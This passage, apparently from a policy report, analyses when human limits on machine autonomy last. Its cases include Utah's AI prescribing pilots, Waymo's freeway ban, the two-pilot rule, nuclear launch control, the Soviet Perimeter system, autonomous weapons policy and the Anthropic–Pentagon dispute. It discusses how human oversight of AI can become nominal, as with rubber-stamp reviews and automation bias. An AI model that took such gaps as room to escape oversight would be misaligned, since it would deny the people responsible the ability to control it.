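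Driverless lines depend on the design of the railway as well as the trains. Paris put doors along the edges of Line 1's platforms so that people could not fall onto the track. The city could adapt the railway to driverless trains because it controlled the whole line. A train or lift that detects a fault can also usually stop and wait for help, whereas an airliner has to keep flying until someone lands it.

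### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from a company called Nolla Health diagnoses acne and prescribes treatment. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

| Stage | What doctors check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
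| Up to 500 patients | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| After that | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None given |

To move to the next stage, the system must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve the move in writing. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription would go back to human review if the system caused serious harm at any point. The system may prescribe only treatments that go on the skin, and it cannot treat children, pregnant patients or severe cases.

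These patient numbers are too small to reveal rare dangers. If none of the first 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 such patients, it could be as high as 0.6%. Even 0.6% would be alarming for a heart drug, but it is less worrying for an acne cream, which is unlikely to do lasting damage. The office says it is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer does more harm or is harder to undo.

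An AI that makes no mistakes could miss the 95% agreement target. If doctors get 8% of cases wrong, it would agree with them on only 92%. A flawed AI could also pass, because doctors who see its recommendation first may approve it too readily. Comparing the patients' skin a few months later would be a better test than agreement alone.

Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, shows how the loosening of oversight can slow down. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that doctors were still approving every renewal about three months after launch. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total before it could seek looser review, but the state later required 250 in each group of medicines and removed two drugs from the list.

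In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. They argued that each renewal requires a doctor to consider side effects, other drugs and whether the treatment still works. State officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), pointing out that doctors still reviewed every case and that the board's role was advisory. The board later set up a group that now comments on new proposals.

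Officials had their own reasons to allow more autonomy. Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's AI office, cited a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Regulators may therefore choose to allow a system they could forbid, and a company can look for a state that will approve its system. The federal government could still object, but according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

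Nolla's chief medical adviser already hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and the company is exploring birth control. If the pilot goes well, the AI could gain autonomy through both less review of acne prescriptions and permission to treat other conditions.

### Waymo's freeway driving

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The same month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways.

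| Date in 2026 | Waymo's freeway driving |
|---|---|
| May | Waymo pauses it after several cars enter closed construction areas |
| July | Waymo starts to resume it |
| 11 November | California bars it |
| By 17 November | Waymo also suspends it in other states |

Waymo's cars stopped driving on freeways in May and began returning in July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). California barred them from freeways after three entered an active construction zone and another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*). Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions.

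The two findings can both be right, since a low average crash rate can hide a dangerous kind of driving. As an invented example, suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes on the same trips, five of them on freeways, and Waymo had 18, also with five on freeways. Waymo would then have had 13 crashes on other roads instead of 95, which is 86% fewer, but no fewer on freeways. Waymo may well be safer on freeways too, but the overall figure can't show whether it is. The figure is even weaker evidence about the risk to construction workers, whom a car could kill in a kind of accident too rare to have happened yet.

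The restriction was narrow. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), Waymo had used freeways in only five of its operating areas, and its cars continued to drive themselves on city streets. To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can recognise and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. California therefore tied the permission to a particular ability, and Waymo could regain it by improving its driving system.

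### Which explanations fit

The table compares five possible reasons for keeping a person in charge. Some entries are matters of judgement, and Waymo appears twice because its cars kept their autonomy on city streets.

| Case | Outsiders must approve it | Organised workers | Public fear | Small saving | Serious failures remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person stayed or autonomy fell** | | | | | |
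| Airliners | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiology | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Sedasys | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes |
| Waymo on freeways | Yes | Some | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Person left or is leaving** | | | | | |
| Lifts | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Few |
| Driverless metros | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | Few |
| Acne prescriptions | Yes | Yes | Some | No | Few so far |
| Waymo on city streets | Yes | Some | Yes | No | Few |

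The cases differ most clearly in their remaining failures. Comparing Waymo's driving on freeways and other roads is especially useful because the company, regulator, cars and customers are the same on both. California restricted only the driving in which it saw a recurring danger. Mistakes at freeway speeds also do more harm, so the severity of failures matters as well as their number.

Airlines have not pushed harder to remove the second pilot partly because the saving per passenger is small. If a second pilot costs $300 an hour and the aircraft carries 150 people, each passenger pays $2 an hour for that pilot. A taxi passenger who pays $25 an hour for a driver has much more to gain from a driverless car. But metros went driverless even though a driver at $60 an hour costs each of 600 passengers only 10 cents an hour. They gained in other ways, such as being able to run extra trains without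 finding extra drivers.

Organised workers can delay automation and influence its terms. In *Safety Starts With 2*, the International Transport Workers' Federation campaigns for at least two pilots at every stage of every flight. Doctors in Utah won changes to the prescription pilot programmes but did not stop them. Lift operators were also organised, but their strike encouraged owners to replace them, and Paris automated Line 1 despite strong transport unions.

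Public fear seems to fade with use. People got used to lifts without operators, and Waymo's robotaxis were still giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026. Fear may return after an accident, particularly if the machine made a mistake no sober person would make.

In all of these cases, people could usually tell whom to hold responsible for harm, so clear liability does not explain the different outcomes. It can even make autonomy easier to grant, since officials may find it easier to approve a pilot when injured patients can still sue. Utah requires every prescription to carry a doctor's name, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to escape responsibility for harm.

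A licensing body can act before anyone is hurt, which courts usually can't. Waymo's freeway incidents caused no injuries that a victim could have sought damages for, but California could still change the company's permit. Licensing also protects cautious firms from less cautious competitors. No European airline can undercut its rivals by flying with one pilot, because EASA's rule applies to all of them.

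### When a cap is likely to last

These cases suggest that a cap on autonomy is most likely to hold under the following conditions:

- The machine still has serious failures that a person could prevent, and it can't simply stop when something goes wrong.
- An outside body must approve the machine before use, can withdraw approval later, and applies the same rule to competitors.
- Removing the last person saves little, perhaps because that person also does other work or has to remain nearby.
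- Organised workers or a worried public will defend the cap if its technical justification weakens.

A cap doesn't need all of these conditions. Eight hand-picked examples from seven technologies can't show how much each condition matters. The conditions also affect one another. For example, a regulator usually keeps a cap because it sees failures, but the machine may fail less often after engineers have spent years trying to satisfy the regulator.

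### Caps that could outlast their reasons

The freeway restriction closely tracks what Waymo's cars can do. If they learn to handle construction zones and the state accepts the evidence, the reason for the restriction disappears. The limits on acne prescriptions track capability less closely, because they also depend on how much harm a mistake could do.

The two-pilot rule currently addresses real problems. The loss of Air France flight 447 also suggests that pilots can struggle when they must suddenly take over from automation. But the rule could outlast these problems, because proving that an aircraft with one pilot is equally safe would take a very long time. Large airliners have roughly one fatal accident per five million flights. To be 95% confident that single-pilot flights were no worse, a regulator would need about 15 million of them without a fatal accident. At 1,000 flights a day,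 that would take 41 years. Regulators could decide sooner by using simulators and records of minor incidents, but that evidence would be less direct.

The transport workers' demand for two pilots on every flight would also still apply if autopilots improved, because it includes no test that a machine could pass. The same is true of any law or payment rule that requires a radiologist to sign every report. Such rules may still be worthwhile, because a person who remains in the job can preserve skills that the machine might erode, as the study of Polish endoscopists suggests, and can take over if the whole system fails.

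Lifts are the clearest example of a cap that was eventually removed but lasted longer than it needed to, at least in small buildings where push buttons had worked for decades. The Victoria line still has operators more than half a century after its trains began driving themselves, although old stations and narrow tunnels give London some reason to keep a member of staff on board.

### How general-purpose AI compares

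The strongest reason to cap autonomy is that a system still fails in serious ways, and this is true of general-purpose AI in many of its uses today. That reason weakens as models improve. An agent can usually stop more safely than an aircraft can, but stopping doesn't help after it has deleted a database or sent a payment that the bank can't recover.

Most firms can start using an AI agent without outside approval. A manager can give it access to email and a payment account in an afternoon, and competitors can do the same. Medicine has places to enforce a limit, because a pharmacist won't supply a prescription drug without a valid prescription. Few companies have anyone in a similar position to stop an agent from changing files it can already edit.

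Utah's approach is hard to extend to all such work. Each agreement covers one company, one product and a defined set of tasks, which lets doctors count the AI's mistakes on similar cases. But an office agent might write code, negotiate with a supplier and update customer records, and doing one of these tasks well is weak evidence that it will do the others well. The developer may also replace the model during a trial (Nolla's first two stages take at least 12 weeks), and a regulator would then have to decide how much of the evidence still applies to the new version.

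Replacing human labor also saves a larger share of the cost in office work and programming than in a cockpit. An airline that removes a pilot still has to pay for the aircraft, fuel and airport, but human time may be most of the cost of a report or a computer program. Once an agent can work without review, a firm can run thousands of copies. Most programmers and office workers have no licensing board that could object.

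General-purpose models face stronger caps when they enter fields that already have them. A model that prescribes drugs needs permission from officials such as Utah's, even if the same model can rewrite a shop's website without asking anyone. So we should expect autonomy to rise unevenly, with large differences between uses of equally capable systems. Governments could narrow these differences by requiring approval before any model can do certain things, such as control a power station or move large sums of money.

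## Weapons and nuclear command

Every European airline must follow the two-pilot rule, but armed forces have no regulator above them, and a country may win a battle because its weapons act faster than its enemy's. Limits on autonomy are therefore hardest to maintain for weapons. Yet governments have kept one of the tightest limits on nuclear weapons, the most destructive they own.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

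In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

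The statement as published has no inspections or penalties, and Russia was not part of it. It covers the decision to launch but not the information behind that decision. Biden's own policy was broader. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) describes it as keeping a human in the loop both for informing a decision on nuclear use and for carrying it out.

Congress followed in December 2024 with Section 1638 of its annual defence act. The section, quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's nuclear decisions. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* lists the section's title as a "sense of Congress", a statement of policy rather than a ban.

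One U.S. Senate bill, summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, would forbid the Defense Department from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Another (U.S. Senate, 2026) would class any use of AI in nuclear command as high-consequence. Unless Congress passes such a law, the American limit on AI autonomy in nuclear command rests largely on stated policy, which a later government can change.

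Reserving the launch decision for humans still leaves room for AI to influence it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that AI will enter US nuclear forces first through early-warning sensors and decision-support tools, and lists automation bias among the hazards. A president could keep the sole right to order a launch and still depend on a machine for nearly all information about the attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. An officer who had spent years with a nearly perfect system might not have doubted it.

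### Why this cap costs little

A quick launch only saves missiles that incoming warheads would otherwise destroy on the ground. The United States keeps more than half of its deployed strategic warheads on submarines, which an enemy can't easily find, so it could retaliate hours after an attack and would gain very little from automating the launch decision.

The rule for acting on a cyber alarm also applies here. Suppose launching on a false alarm would be 100 times as harmful as waiting for a person during a real attack. Automatic launch then makes sense only if an alarm is at least 99% likely to be real. Suppose also that a real surprise attack comes once in 10,000 years and the sensors never miss one.

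| How often false alarms occur | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 0.1% |
| Once in 1,000 years | 9% |
| Once in 10,000 years | 50% |
| Once in 1,000,000 years | 99% |

Even if AI cut false alarms a hundredfold, from the rate in the first row to the rate in the second, it would still fall far short. Nobody could run a test long enough to confirm the rate in the last row. Better AI therefore gives a country whose forces would survive an attack almost no reason to automate the launch.

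The threshold is lower for a country that expects a first strike to destroy its leaders or its missiles. It falls from 99% to 50% if waiting would be as harmful as a mistaken launch. AI could push countries toward this position. The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI might erode a country's assured ability to strike back, for example if better sensors let a rival find its submarines.

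Countries with secure forces give up little by exercising restraint, so the Biden–Xi statement is weak evidence that rivals can agree on caps that would require them to give up something they value.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders in the early 1980s feared that American missiles based in Europe could kill them before they had time to order a response. Soviet engineers built a system called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand, so that retaliation would not depend on those leaders surviving. It began operating in 1985. According to people who worked on it, it was meant to function like this:

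1. The leadership switches the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the system checks whether it can still reach the high command.
3. If it detects explosions and can't reach the high command, authority to launch passes to a few officers in a deep bunker.
4. On the officers' order, special rockets fly over the country and broadcast launch commands to the surviving missiles.

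Soviet planners considered and rejected a version of Perimeter without the officers. The system therefore delegated only part of the decision to machines, and fear of a first strike explains it better than advances in machine capability do. It may have made accidental war less likely, because a leader who is sure of retaliation can wait to see whether a doubtful alarm is real. In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service.

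### Weapons that can't wait

A ship's crew can have much less time to react than a president. A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can find, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches it to automatic mode. Like the relay on a power line, it was made autonomous decades before modern AI because a person would have been too slow.

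Automated weapons can kill the wrong people. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had been trained to trust the software. The board recommended giving the operators more control.

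Lost communications are another reason to delegate. Many attack drones in Ukraine send video to a pilot who steers them by radio, and both sides jam the signal. Some drones carry software that takes over when the link fails and steers the final stretch to a target the pilot has marked. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, it reduces the number of drones needed per hit from about 7 to about 1.3.

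Engineers can also counter jamming without making the drone more autonomous. Russia and Ukraine both fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming can't affect, so the pilot stays in control until impact. The fibre adds weight and limits range.

In both kinds of drone, a person picks the target, but weapons that pick their own targets existed before the war in Ukraine. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, searches an area for enemy radars and dives into any it finds. A machine can easily recognise a transmitting radar, but telling a soldier from a civilian is much harder.

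### What US policy asks for

US policy allows all of these weapons. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says the 2012 version neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the revision, called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

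A commander could therefore exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to release a weapon that then selects individual targets itself. The directive controls such weapons mainly by requiring senior officials to review most of them before development and again before the military fields them. It exempts some defences against fast attacks if an operator supervises them.

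On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering a new version of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the explicit purpose is to keep pace with AI capabilities. This ties the rules on autonomy to capability more directly than anything in the company surveys, although a yearly review could also tighten the rules. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for clearer definitions because people use the term "autonomous weapons" for very different things. In June, US Senator Gallego (2026) had warned against a rewrite that compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

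The Pentagon's wider AI strategy favours speed. In a January memo, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, told its staff that moving too slowly was a greater danger than using AI with "imperfect alignment". It wants new AI models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and it set up a board that can waive requirements not written into law. Under the competition argument, rivalry should make deployers reason this way, and the memo documents one doing so. But the memo doesn't order anyone to remove people from decisions to fire.

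In September the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). In December officials were still working to establish it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Governments have been slow to agree on international rules for autonomous weapons. They have discussed the subject since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, which works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. By the start of 2026, the talks had produced guiding principles but no treaty. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia voting against. The United States voted for it but opposed a similar resolution in 2025. The expert group running the convention talks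 was due to finish its work in time for a review conference in November 2026.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that sells AI to an army can also try to limit its autonomy. Anthropic's terms for military use of Claude had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

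Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about capability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, but that frontier AI was not yet reliable enough to run them and proper guardrails did not exist. Anthropic offered to help make the systems more reliable. Its limit on autonomous weapons could therefore disappear as models improve. Its objection to surveillance, however, gets stronger as models improve, because better models make it easier to combine scattered records into a full picture of someone's life.

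The Pentagon's objection was about who makes operational decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In a memo quoted in the court order, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic wanted an approval role in the chain of operational decisions. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

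The Pentagon's best example is the phone call, which would put a private company's employee in the loop in the middle of a fight, when delay is most harmful. Anthropic answered that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

Both sides said they wanted people involved. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman saying in February that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". They disagreed over whether a supplier could write that limit into a contract.

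On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Two courts have since reached different results under different laws:

- In August, the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. It added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.
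- In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under another statute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says that Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October and that the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, describes the ruling as 2–1 and expects the full court to rehear it.

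Neither court case is about whether AI should control weapons, and competition may do more than the courts to settle that question. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. As in the two-firm game, a supplier that is alone in keeping a limit can lose the customer without changing what the customer does. Amodei's argument about reliability would be more persuasive if rival suppliers tested their models and reached the same conclusion.

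### Where the person stayed

| Decision | Cost of waiting for a person | Possible result of a machine's mistake | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch, with forces that survive attack | Small | Nuclear war | The national leader |
| Nuclear launch after the leaders are dead (Perimeter) | No retaliation | Nuclear war | Officers with authority given in advance |
| Firing at a missile seconds away | A lost ship | A friendly aircraft shot down | The machine, while a person supervises |
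| Final approach of a jammed drone | Most drones miss | The wrong vehicle hit | A person picks the target and the drone finishes the attack |

Weapons gained autonomy where jamming or the need for speed made human control a handicap, even when the machines were simple. Autonomy stayed low where delegating decisions added terrible risk and little advantage. Nuclear launch, unlike piloting an aircraft, has no outside licensing body, but it meets two other conditions for a lasting cap on autonomy, because serious failures remain possible and removing the person brings little benefit.

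These are only a few cases, and they don't separate the harm of waiting from the harm of a mistake very well. Perimeter is the most useful comparison because the possible harm was the same as for any other nuclear launch. When Soviet leaders came to believe that waiting might leave them unable to respond at all, they loosened the cap on autonomy but still kept people in the last step.

### What outsiders can check

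Satellite photos can show a missile silo, but not whether a drone needs a person's approval to attack. The same drone may need approval in one software mode and not in another. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that could attack without a data link to an operator. Nobody has established publicly whether the drones chose any targets there by themselves.

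Suppliers may also know little about how the military uses their models. The California court found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once it was in use. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare existed only in the contract, so the Pentagon could have broken it without Anthropic finding out. A company can train a model to observe some limits, but the Pentagon could then choose a model without them.

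Human approval is also easier to announce than to assess. In 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* cited intelligence officers who said reviewers had often spent about 20 seconds on each target in Gaza suggested by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts check targets independently. At 20 seconds each, one reviewer could approve 180 targets an hour, and an official record would show a human decision for every one.

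Governments that keep people in charge of their weapons have trouble proving it. An army that wrongly believes its rival has removed human control feels the same pressure to do so as if the rival really had.
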